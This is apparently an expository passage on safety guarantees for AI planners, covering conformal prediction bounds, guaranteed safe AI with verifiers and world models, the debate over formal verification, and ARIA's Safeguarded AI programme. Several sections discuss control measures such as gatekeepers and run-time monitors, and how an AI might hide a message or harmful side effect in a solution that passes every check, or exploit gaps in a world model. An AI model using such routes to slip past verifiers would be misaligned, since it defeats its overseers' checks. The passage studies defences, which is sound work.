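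Their remedy is an imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the porters never wedge doors open under one of these hypotheses, the imitator gives that action zero probability. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help, and these requests become rarer over time. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do, so a limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people. Cohen and colleagues could not test this imitator because no one knows how to compute it efficiently. They mention ensembles as a possible approximation but hesitate to recommend them where a catastrophe is possible. An ensemble can miss a plausible hypothesis, as one trained on ten clear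 corridor trips would.

### Driving beyond the recorded data

Keeping a planner close to known behaviour is least attractive when that behaviour is not good enough. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for self-driving cars. A planner that stays within its data can hardly improve on the drivers who produced that data. To do better, it has to try actions that competent drivers seldom take, which exposes it to model exploitation. Data from real mistakes would correct the model, but nobody can collect it on public roads.

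One solution is to train the world model on more varied driving before using it to plan. In the CARLA simulator, researchers recorded 13 partly trained drivers and an expert whose controls they sometimes disturbed. The recordings cover over 54,000 episodes and include more than 30,000 collisions. At every step, they also recorded what the expert would have done. A world model trained on this data could learn what happens after mistakes. The researchers also trained a network to predict the probability of a collision, which the planner subtracts from a plan's score.

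In recordings, hard braking often comes just before a crash, so the collision predictor can learn that braking is a sign of danger. That forecast is sound, but a planner using it would avoid braking. Qu and colleagues therefore penalised the predictor whenever it gave a higher risk to the same manoeuvre with more braking.

Several versions were compared on 76 routes. The driving score, where 1 is perfect, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations.

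| Version | Driving score | Routes completed without a collision | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert, no planning | 0.65 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Planner without collision term | 0.62 | 38% | 20.6 |
| Planner with collision term | 0.70 | 50% | 12.7 |
| After practice in the simulator | 0.77 | 58% | 8.8 |
| After retraining with more pedestrian data | 0.80 | 62% | 5.5 |

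Planning alone did not significantly change the score. The planner got stuck less often than the imitator but ran more than four times as many red lights. The collision term and the practice each brought a significant improvement. During practice, the planner drove for 28 simulated hours while its model, reward estimates and collision predictor were updated from the results. Updating only the model of the car's surroundings brought a small improvement that was not significant, so the scoring of predicted futures also needed correction. The last increase in the score was not significant either, although the penalties for collisions and violations fell significantly.

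All of this took place in simulation, where collisions are harmless, and used a bird's-eye view that no real car has. Practice raised the driving score in the four towns where the planner had practised, but not in two others that had supplied no training data.

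## Statistical guarantees for the plan that is chosen

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to put a region around each new prediction that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The method needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), but planners tend to violate even those.

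### A bound from past errors

Suppose the delivery robot's world model forecasts where the robot will be in 15 steps. Engineers keep 99 recorded trips out of training as a *calibration set* and measure how far each forecast was from the robot's actual position. They take the 95th smallest of the 99 errors, say 0.4 metres. On the next trip they draw a circle of that radius around the forecast, and the robot has at least a 95 percent probability of ending up inside it.

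This follows from counting. If the new trip comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list of all 100. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 smallest, and then it cannot exceed 0.4 metres. In general, with n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate α, the bound q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error, and

P(new error ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

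The theorem holds however bad the model is, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) emphasise in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, but a bad model gets circles too large to be useful. The calibration cases and the new case must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Independent cases from a single source meet this condition.

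Guaranteeing a very low miss rate requires a lot of data. With fewer than 1/α − 1 calibration cases, the required quantile lies beyond the largest observed error, so the bound is infinite. A guarantee of at most one miss in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 calibration trips. The guaranteed probability is also an average over situations. Since the porters take the corridor on only 2 trips in 100, the circles could miss on every corridor trip and still be right 98 percent of the time.

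### How search breaks the guarantee

Now suppose the planner compares 1,000 candidate plans. For 950 of them, the robot would end inside the predicted circle. For the other 50, the model wrongly predicts that the robot will fit through a narrow gap and arrive early. A plan drawn at random therefore has a 95 percent chance of ending inside its circle. But the planner picks the plan with the earliest predicted arrival, which is always one of the 50, so the chosen plan always ends outside its circle. The engineers calibrated correctly, and the 95 percent figure still holds for the candidates as a group, but as with the optimiser's curse, it is a mistake to apply it to the plan that the planner selects.

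One repair is to make the bound hold for all the candidates at once. If each of N candidates misses with a probability of at most α/N, the probability that any of them misses is at most α, so the bound holds whichever one the planner chooses. For 1,000 candidates and a total miss probability of at most 5 percent, this requires at least 19,999 calibration cases and makes the circles larger. Each candidate must also come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. The cross-entropy method violates this condition after its first round, because it draws later candidates from a distribution fitted to the best earlier candidates.

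Engineers can instead calibrate on the planner's own output. They run the complete planner on 99 sample deliveries, execute the plan it returns each time, and record only the errors on those plans. If the next delivery is a problem of the same kind, its chosen plan is exchangeable with the 99, however extensively the planner searches. However, someone has to execute all the plans, including the bad ones, and repeat the calibration whenever the planner changes.

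Using the new bound can change which plans the planner picks. Larger circles make it avoid narrow gaps, so its plans differ from those in the calibration set. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a guarantee may stop holding in this way when a control system updates its safety margins. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies predictors whose deployment changes the data they receive. It looks for guarantees at a stable point, where the predictor is already the best one for the data that result from its deployment.

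### Reweighting the calibration cases

A third repair keeps the old calibration data but counts some cases more than others. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, developed it for what they call *feedback covariate shift*. A model learns from data, an algorithm uses the model to choose new inputs, and the world responds to any given input as it always did. Only the choice of inputs has changed, so each calibration case x gets the weight

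w(x) = (probability of choosing x now) / (probability of x in the old data)

and the bound becomes a quantile of the weighted errors. The new case counts too, with its own weight and an error that might be infinite.

Suppose the porters' logs contain 100 trips, two of them through the corridor, and the planner now always takes the corridor. The corridor trips each get a weight of 50 and the courtyard trips a weight of 0. Prediction errors from two trips are too few for a 95 percent bound, so the prediction region is infinite. A finite region would require 19 corridor trips, which at that rate means logging about 950 porter trips.

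This calculation treats the model as fixed, which is valid if its training and calibration data are separate. When data are too scarce to split, Fannjiang and colleagues use the same cases for training and calibration. To weight each case, they work out which inputs the algorithm would have favoured if the model had trained on the new case instead of that case.

They tested the method on protein design, using a family of 8,192 protein variants. Earlier experiments had measured the brightness of every variant. A model trained on 96 to 384 variants predicted brightness, and the algorithm drew new variants with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). A KL penalty favours policies of this form, and a larger λ means stronger optimisation. For blue light, the 90 percent intervals contained the true value in at most 92.4 percent of trials, so they were hardly wider than necessary.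 However, the intervals widened as λ rose, and with little training data and strong optimisation, many spanned the entire range of measured values.

For red light, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2 the lower end of the interval became less likely to exceed the brightness of an existing parent protein. A designer looking only at the predictions would have seen no reason to stop at λ = 2. In another experiment, with virus proteins and a neural network, over 17 percent of the designs had infinite intervals at the strongest setting. These intervals are useless for choosing a protein, but the designer can take them as a sign that the search has gone too far from the data.

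*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) applies reweighting to world models. If a new policy leaves the world's response to each state and action unchanged, the weights depend only on states and actions, so engineers can estimate them before they see any outcome. The new policy may choose only actions that had some probability under the old one. A planner that always returns the single best plan from a continuous range doesn't meet this requirement, because the old policy gave that exact plan a probability of zero. The protein algorithm meets it because it chooses at random, as a quantilizer does. Even then, according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the weights are hard to compute when there are very many possible actions.

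### Tubes around a latent plan

Several recent systems attach conformal bounds to learned world models. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the model's error one step at a time. Its planner chooses a path and rules for correcting deviations from it, then computes a *tube*, the set of states the robot could reach if every step's error stayed within its bound. The whole tube must avoid states marked as violations by a classifier, which is calibrated separately on images of known violations. For a plan of T steps, the method allows each step a δ/T chance of exceeding its error bound, so the real states stay in the tube throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

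The planner was tested from about 35 random starting points per task. The table's figures are percentages of trials. In the middle column, the safety constraint applies only to the predicted path.

| Task | Safe, no constraint | Safe, constraint on path | Safe, constraint on tube | Safe and reached goal, tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cube (arm moves a cube) | 0 | 31 | 94 | 94 |
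| Rope (two arms hold a rope) | 54 | 69 | 100 | 89 |

The tubes clearly helped on Cube and Rope, although with 35 trials and no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 8 percent.

The theorem assumes that the errors met during control are exchangeable with the calibration errors. The calibration data, 80,000 to 200,000 transitions per task, came from an expert policy, a scripted planner and random rope movements, whereas the errors during control occur along paths that the new planner has optimised through the model. Nath and colleagues argue that the two kinds of transition are similar, and they restrict the tube to a region of familiar latent states. This restriction gives the assumption only weak support, because Tian and colleagues found that a predicted state's distance from the training data hardly separated working plans from adversarial ones. Without tubes,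 the restriction also had no consistent effect on safety, which rose from 25 to 31 percent on Cube but fell from 78 to 69 percent on Rope.

The main text describes the calibration set as held out, but according to the appendix it comes from the same expert rollouts that were used to train the models. If the models had already been trained on those transitions, their errors on them would be smaller than on new ones. For Rope, the researchers also set the allowed miss rate at 0.4, so the guarantee there is at most 60 percent even if every assumption holds.

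### A shield for parking

*JEPA-Shield* calibrates its error bound over whole paths. For each of 1,000 held-out trajectories, it takes the largest error in predicted position or heading at any step, scaled by how hard that step is to predict. The 951st smallest of these errors sets the width of a tube around each new predicted path, which gives a 95 percent chance that the tube contains the true path at every step. The shield keeps a plan only as far as the tube stays clear of obstacles and the vehicle can still stop safely. If no part of the plan passes these checks, the vehicle follows a stopping plan that has already passed them.

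In simulation, the system parked a car in 84.4 percent of trials, a tractor with a trailer in 82.3 percent, and a car in a photorealistic scene in 99.0 percent. None of the 288 trials had a collision or other violation, so the true rate is probably below about 1 percent. Without the shield, 34.4 percent of the tractor trials were unsafe. With the shield but no allowance for prediction error, violations occurred in two of the three settings and fewer trials succeeded.

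The 1,000 calibration trajectories used actions recorded from experts and other controllers, whereas the planner evaluates between 960 and 3,840 candidates for each decision. The designers acknowledge that their bound does not hold for all candidates at once, and that it applies to the selected plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration cases. Making the bound hold for all 3,840 candidates by dividing the 5 percent error rate equally among them would require at least 76,799 calibration trajectories. The bound also doesn't cover errors in the obstacle map, which a separate network produces from the camera image.

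The theorem also covers only a plan that the vehicle executes to the end, but in the tests the vehicle made a new plan every 0.2 seconds. One manoeuvre lasted 25.4 seconds and used about 127 plans, each with its own 5 percent allowance. The tests recorded no violations, which is much better than what the theorem guarantees for a whole manoeuvre. This is probably due in part to the fresh images and to a vehicle that moves at 1.5 metres per second at most and can always stop.

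### Regions that do not depend on the plan

Choosing among plans does not weaken a statistical guarantee if the uncertain quantity does not depend on which plan the robot picks. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) calibrate forecasts of how other vehicles will move, while the robot's own motion follows a known formula. For each calibration case, they record the largest scaled forecast error over all vehicles, times and forecast lengths. The regions they build from these errors contain every other vehicle for the whole run with 90 percent probability. The guarantee therefore still holds when the robot compares any number of plans and replans at every step.

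The traffic may still differ from the calibration data. Rahaman and colleagues measure how fast the other vehicles move sideways at the start of a run, then use a generative model to produce synthetic forecast errors for similar traffic. They calibrate on these synthetic errors and enlarge the regions to allow for their difference from real ones. For example, if the two distributions differ in at most 5 percent of their probability, using roughly the 95th percentile instead of the 90th is enough. The probability of a collision-free run is then at least 90 percent, if the allowance is large enough and the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step.

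In ten simulated two-lane environments, the enlarged regions met the 90 percent target and the robot almost never collided. The experiments measured collisions and coverage, but not how often the robot reached its goal. A robot that planned only once collided often when its regions were calibrated on a single kind of traffic. Replanning prevented many of these collisions even when the regions covered less than they should, so a low collision rate is poor evidence that a region is valid.

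The guarantee depends on the other vehicles ignoring the robot. Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work the case where they react to its plan, for instance by braking when it changes lanes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) takes up this case. Exchangeability fails at every update from a policy π_j to the next, so the method adds to the old safety radius the most that the update could add to the error:

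new radius = old radius + β · ‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖

Small updates thus preserve most of the evidence from the previous policy. But someone has to supply β, an upper bound on how strongly a change of policy can affect the errors, and this bound would be hard to know when the model is predicting people in a hospital corridor.

### Adjusting the bound during the run

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, update their bound while the robot is working. At each step they compare the latent state that the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new image. A method called *adaptive conformal inference* then adjusts the miss rate α_t that it uses to set the next bound:

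α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the last error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_t, which widens the next region, and a run of hits narrows the regions again. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from the target α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(λT), even if the data are not exchangeable.

A safety filter uses the error bound. A separate policy proposes each action, and a learned value function rates the safety of the predicted next state. The filter takes the lowest rating in the region within the error bound, and if that is too low, it hands control to a backup policy. To keep the region from growing too large, Cao and Bansal cap its radius at a value calibrated on 100 trajectories in simulation and 30 on a real robot arm. With the cap, the theorem again depends on exchangeability.

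The guarantee is weak. With the settings used for the real arm, there is at least a 75 percent probability that misses occur on no more than a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the T steps. At 15 steps per second, a ten-second run could miss on 56 percent of its steps and still satisfy the bound. The bound also weights all misses equally, although a miss just before a collision matters far more than one in open space.

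The filter nevertheless worked well in tests. When a simulated car reached a slippery patch that the model had not encountered before, the predictions of an ensemble of networks kept agreeing until the car crashed. In the same situation, the observed prediction error rose at once, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away. They also replayed recorded attempts in 480 runs on the real arm, which had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best alternative.

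In a simulated task, the same type of arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, and the filter had the fewest failures under ordinary model errors. When the researchers disturbed the model's timing or delayed its images, the filter had the highest success rate. An alternative that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe failed less often but frequently stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more episodes unfinished, because the original policy had not learned to resume after an interruption.

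Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and claim no formal guarantee of safety. It can respond only after it observes an error, so it gives no warning if the first bad prediction is about the collision itself. They add that exchangeability can fail when the calibration trajectories contain no recovery actions, because the filter then takes the robot into situations the calibration did not cover.

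## Guaranteed safe AI and proofs relative to a world model

Conformal guarantees are based on recorded errors, so they weaken when a planner enters situations the records don't cover. Engineers could instead write down everything that might happen and prove that an action is safe in every case. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of methods *guaranteed safe AI*. They think tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because a test result holds only under conditions like those of the test. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles, but its failure rate may change when other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

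David Dalrymple proposed a forerunner of guaranteed safe AI, called *open agency architecture*, in 2022. The 2024 paper credits a related idea, Eric Drexler's open agency model, in which separate parts of a system specify a problem, solve it and check the solution. Guaranteed safe AI keeps this division. A powerful AI may propose anything, but its proposal has no effect on the world until a separate component has checked it.

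### World model, specification and verifier

Besides the AI and a world model, the framework has a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. With S for the set of states, A for actions, O for observations, Π for policies and M for world models, the formal definition is

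m : S × A → sets of probability distributions over O × S

ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]

V : Π × M → subsets of [0, 1]

Unlike the world models of MuZero or Dreamer, the world model m may return a set of probability distributions instead of one. For the delivery robot, it could give a range of 0 to 15 percent for the share of days when trolleys block the corridor, without indicating which figures in that range are more likely.

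The specification ψ gives each policy a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the robot never hits anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues require an upper limit so that a policy can satisfy the specification completely, after which the AI gains nothing from further optimization. The AI may also act only if its policy meets the specification, whereas the planner in LeCun's design can accept a higher guardrail cost in exchange for doing better on the task.

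The verifier V computes or estimates the value of ψ, and may return a range such as 0.999 to 1. A system counts as guaranteed safe if that range lies within limits that society has set, ideally after public deliberation. The paper also requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, which is the most demanding condition.

"Guaranteed" covers a wide range here. The paper ranks verifiers on eleven levels, starting with no guarantee and ad hoc tests. At level 6, the verifier estimates the probability of failure by a method that would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever, so the estimate can be wrong whenever the method stops. At level 8, the verifier also reports how much it has left uncovered. At level 9, it gives a *sound bound*, meaning that the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is never higher than the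 stated one. Proofs that the probability is zero are included in this level. Level 10 adds that people can read the proof. The paper's definition of a guarantee includes those that hold only in the limit, but the paper says that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

World models have levels too. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect, like Dreamer's, is at level 1. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

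### From a proposed controller to a fallback

Suppose a neural network steers the delivery robot and proposes a speed v every 0.2 seconds. The specification is that the robot must never touch a person while it is moving. In the world model, people move at no more than w = 2 metres per second, and the brakes reduce the robot's speed by at least b = 1 metre per second each second. People can move in any direction, so the proof has to cover someone who turns and hurries straight at the robot.

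Braking from speed v takes at most v/b seconds. In that time the robot covers up to v²/(2b) metres and a person up to wv/b metres. The robot can therefore stop in time if the nearest person is at least this far away:

R(v) = v²/(2b) + wv/b

Call such a situation *recoverable*. Before the robot follows a proposal, the verifier checks that the situation will still be recoverable 0.2 seconds later, even if the person approaches at full speed:

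distance − 0.2(v + w) ≥ R(v)

At 1 metre per second, this requires a distance of 3.1 metres. If the network proposes that speed with a nurse 2 metres away, the verifier rejects the proposal and the robot brakes. The robot starts in a recoverable situation, every accepted proposal leads to another one, and braking can stop the robot in time from all of them. Within the model, the robot therefore never touches anyone while moving, however long it runs and however badly the network was trained.

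This argument, called the *certificate*, can be very hard to find for a realistic system but is much easier to check. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, so people need to trust only that code, not the AI that found the proof.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), written by a co-author of the 2024 paper, describes a general version of this arrangement called the *black-box simplex architecture*. The verifier only has to show that, over the next couple of steps, a simpler backup controller could still take over and recover. It does not have to show that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely.

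Now suppose a cleaner mops the corridor, and the brakes can slow the robot by only 0.5 metres per second each second. The robot then needs 5.6 metres to stop from full speed instead of 3.1. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to a dry floor. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add a *run-time monitor*, which compares observations with what the model allows. If the robot slows down less than the model allows, the monitor hands control to a backup controller with a proof that rests on weaker assumptions. This controller might be designed for very poor brakes and drive slowly to the nearest parking bay.

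They describe a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. The car has a full set of rules for the conditions it was designed for and a smaller core set for all others. Monitors are meant to predict when the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. Simply switching the AI off would be dangerous, because a moving car needs a controller.

The monitor may also detect the problem too late, for example if the robot first brakes on the wet floor because a patient has appeared 4 metres away. Designers could make the robot test its brakes every few metres, but they would need to have thought of wet floors.

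### What changes for the transfer of trust

An ordinary planner tends to choose plans that the model overrates. A proof over every behaviour the model allows removes that opportunity. If the true probabilities lie within the set m(s, a) for every state and action, then for every policy

true probability of a violation ≤ highest probability of a violation under m

This holds for all policies at once, so it doesn't matter how many the planner compared or how it chose among them. Yu and colleagues' penalty had the same property when its estimate of the model's error was never too low. Engineers could replace the planner with a stronger one and keep the world model and specification, as long as the verifier checked the new planner's output. This comes close to the hope of certifying the predictor once and then using it with any planner.

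However, the guarantee holds only if the true probabilities lie within the set everywhere the planner can go, and engineers cannot establish that from the porters' logs. With a range of 0 to 15 percent for blockages, the corridor has a guaranteed return of 0.86 × 0.85, or 0.73, so a planner that maximises the guaranteed return takes the courtyard at 0.84, which is the correct choice. If engineers had set the range at 0 to 1.5 percent, the corridor's guaranteed return would be 0.85. The planner would choose the corridor with a valid proof, but the actual return would average 0.77.

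So the search can still exploit whatever the model leaves out. If the world model doesn't include fire, a plan that parks the robot in front of a fire door can be certified. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified computer systems that attackers broke into through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs about the software did not cover.

They also state that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 percent, this bound falls to 37 percent after 100 steps, the same figure as in Lobel and Parr's analysis of model error. Keeping it at 99.9 percent over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a million. Because ε is the probability of error on the steps that the chosen policy takes, the planner's choice of policy can change it.

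### Cautious models and what they cost

The main answer to the problem of coverage is *over-approximation*, which means using a model that allows more behaviours than the world produces. Ammann distinguishes accurate models from exact ones. The statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without giving the exact temperature. A model made of such statements is *sound* if all of them are true, even if it leaves a great deal open.

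The robot's model is of this kind, and it slows the robot considerably. With a person 1 metre away, the verifier allows the robot at most 0.26 metres per second. If the robot cannot see behind the curtains on a ward, a sound model has to include the possibility that someone may step out from any of them. Passing 30 metres of curtains at a distance of 1 metre then takes almost two minutes instead of 30 seconds. If the model also allows for people who move at 3 metres per second, the limit falls to 0.12 metres per second. If it allows for people who move at 5 metres per second, which a running visitor could reach, the robot cannot move at all within a metre of anyone.

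Ammann gives an example from biology. Predicting exactly how a virus will affect someone would take an impossible amount of computation. She argues that guaranteeing it cannot infect people would only require modelling how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, in a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no combination lets the virus in, it cannot infect them. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, since they too have to enter cells. It covers only infection, so a sequence that codes for a toxin might still pass.

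When engineers cannot set the limits by hand, they can use many models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest learning a probability distribution over possible theories from data. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI develops this idea into bounds on the probability of harm. The verifier can then account for uncertainty about the theories or require the policy to be safe under all of them. Under the second, stricter rule, adding a theory can only rule out more actions. Like an ensemble, the method fails if every theory misses the same thing.

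Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, since such a model would be a human-level AI. They propose leaving people's choices open and making the verifier cover all of them, which is the approach used in the robot's model. This works well for collisions, because the speed at which people can move limits the worst they can do. A corresponding limit for conversations is much harder to identify.

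Designers can also shorten the period a proof must cover. For example, the AI might run for an hour and then stop or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This makes the proof easier and gives errors in the model less time to build up, but it interrupts the AI's work, and the proof doesn't cover harm that occurs after the period ends.

### The dispute over formal verification

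The proposal soon attracted critics. Ammann's reply addresses two in particular: Andrew Dickson, who wrote an essay on the limits of such proofs, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds). Hatfield-Dodds, who had maintained a popular tool that tests software with random inputs, spoke in a personal capacity. He said he liked formal verification but thought many papers claimed too much for it.

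Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, which only roughly match the real world. When NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed. They had no guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. Ammann accepts that every guarantee concerns a model and answers that a sound over-approximation is enough. She adds that all methods for making AI safe depend on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. That is an advantage, but it does not show that anyone can write assumptions about a Mars landing that are both sound and narrow enough to allow the landing.

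Dickson also argues that a proof about the physical world would need extremely detailed data about the world's starting state. On this point the reply seems right, because only a model that predicts exactly what will happen needs such data. The hospital robot's verifier does not need the location of everyone in the building, only confirmation that nobody is within 3.1 metres.

Critics also complain that supporters promise a failure rate of zero when engineers can offer only estimates. Ammann calls this a false choice. A verifier can prove an upper bound on a risk, such as at most a 1 percent chance that a component will overheat. Dickson expects any guarantees to cover only short periods, and Ammann replies that short periods are enough if a backup controller can always recover. This reply is convincing for a robot with brakes, but it depends on having a safe state to return to. After some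 actions, such as releasing an organism or publishing a secret, no such state exists.

Dickson and Ammann disagree most sharply about which dangers the method could address. Dickson sees no prospect of provably safe DNA synthesis machines or chatbots that provably never misinform, and concludes that proofs against an AI escaping human control are less likely still. Ammann concedes much of this. She considers the approach unsuited to chatbots, chaotic systems and problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it where the science is solid, as in electrical grids, supply chains and some research and development. It is meant for AI systems dangerous enough that people should not interact with them directly, but not so capable that they could discover new physics by thought and simulation alone. An AI that could do that might act in ways that no model based on known physics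 covers.

Hatfield-Dodds begins with the difficulty of verifying the AI itself. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and proofs that treat its rounded numbers as exact would be worthless. Ammann largely agrees but replies that nobody needs to verify the network, because the verifier checks what the network proposes, as it did for the robot's speed.

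A more serious objection is that the framework has not solved the problem but "moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort directly on working out what could go wrong. The objection is accurate, because even with a proof, trust in the action depends on trust in the world model. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on the hazard. Engineers can measure how hard a robot's brakes work and how fast people run, and can use those two numbers to check an unlimited variety of proposals from the network. For many other hazards, nobody knows which quantities to measure.

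The difficulty of a safety proof depends on how the problem is posed, as a dispute about DNA synthesis shows. Hatfield-Dodds criticised a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which he understood to require a proof that a sequence is safe for people. He said this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro answered that they had meant something simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make any others. That seems achievable, but the board would have to make the biological judgement, and the machine would refuse every new sequence until the board had considered it.

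Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people could avoid dangerous AI by using it only to write verified tools. In many tasks such tools would be worse than machine learning, and a user can turn a tool into an agent as easily as changing the last line of Karnofsky's program. Omohundro proposes putting a *gatekeeper* between AI systems and the things they could damage. It lets a solution through only if it comes with a valid proof. The gatekeeper protects only the equipment it guards, so an agent could still act through any equipment that lacks one.

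An AI might also hide a message or a harmful side effect in a solution that passes every check. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only provide that solution or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. Few practical problems have only one acceptable answer. If 1,024 delivery schedules meet the specification, the choice among them can carry ten bits. Where uniqueness is too strict, Ammann would accept a limit on the number of bits instead. One commenter asked what share of economically valuable work could meet such conditions, and how anyone would write a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

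Dickson and Ammann also differ on how much AI will help. Dickson grants that AI is getting better at proofs but thinks the hard part is building the models and specifications, and that AI may come too late to help with those. Ammann notes that success rates on one benchmark for automated proofs had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year. She expects AI assistants to help experts draft models and find counterexamples, much as they already help programmers. She would not let AI write the models on its own, because its mistakes or bad intentions could then end up in the assumptions.

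Dickson also argues that a machine's owner cannot easily tell whether the proof describes that machine. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, but concedes that people would also have to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

One commenter who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted remained unpersuaded. The commenter thought supporters have closed, well-understood domains in mind when they call the method feasible, but powerful AI in general when they call it necessary. The commenter also doubted that useful sound models were possible at all, called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The commenter added that anyone who had a guarantee would not need run-time monitoring. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, which is what the monitor checks. The request for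 a demonstration is harder to answer, though another commenter thought it premature, since the paper was less than a year old and several projects were already under way.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Many of those projects belong to *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research. Under the original plan, mathematicians and computer scientists would create a language for world models, specifications and certificates, and a machine-learning group would train AI systems to use that language. Other teams would then apply the resulting gatekeeper to real problems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples. ARIA hoped that success would help build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through gatekeepers.

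The work on theory began with 22 projects. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine British teams would work on applications. ARIA offered a single grant of £18 million for machine learning, with applications due by 1 October 2025.

ARIA never awarded that grant. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Many of the skills the grant was meant to develop now seemed likely to appear soon without it, and he had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would reject every applicant. ARIA chose to put more effort into the mathematical tools, which future models from any company could use. He said his conviction in the programme's vision had not changed.

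ARIA later also dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications, which were meant to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA said the plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that progress had proved this false. Existing projects continued to their planned end.

Ammann, who took over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026). The £18 million went to the tools. Because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. The new tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write models, programs and proofs together while a few people direct and audit them. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications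 and the assumptions around them, so people most need to check those. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds had already identified these as the source of difficulty.

The change does not refute the approach, because none of the stated reasons is that a proof failed or that a world model turned out to be impossible to build. It gives some support to Ammann's forecast about AI assistance, although mainly for proofs, where Dickson had expected progress too. But it postpones the test that matters most for planners. In software, the rules of the programming language determine what a program does, so the world model only has to add assumptions about the program's inputs, the hardware and what attackers can do. Proving that a power grid or a hospital robot is safe requires much more knowledge about the world.

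Software offers a strong precedent. Under HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, engineers built systems with formally verified components, including an operating-system kernel called seL4. The systems withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But the proofs took a great deal of skilled labour, which grew quickly with the size of the system. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control.

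By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. Its call for proposals also invited teams to attack the verified systems. The award for each team that builds a verified system is £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The attackers are important because they can look for whatever the builders' assumptions left out, which a proof cannot do.

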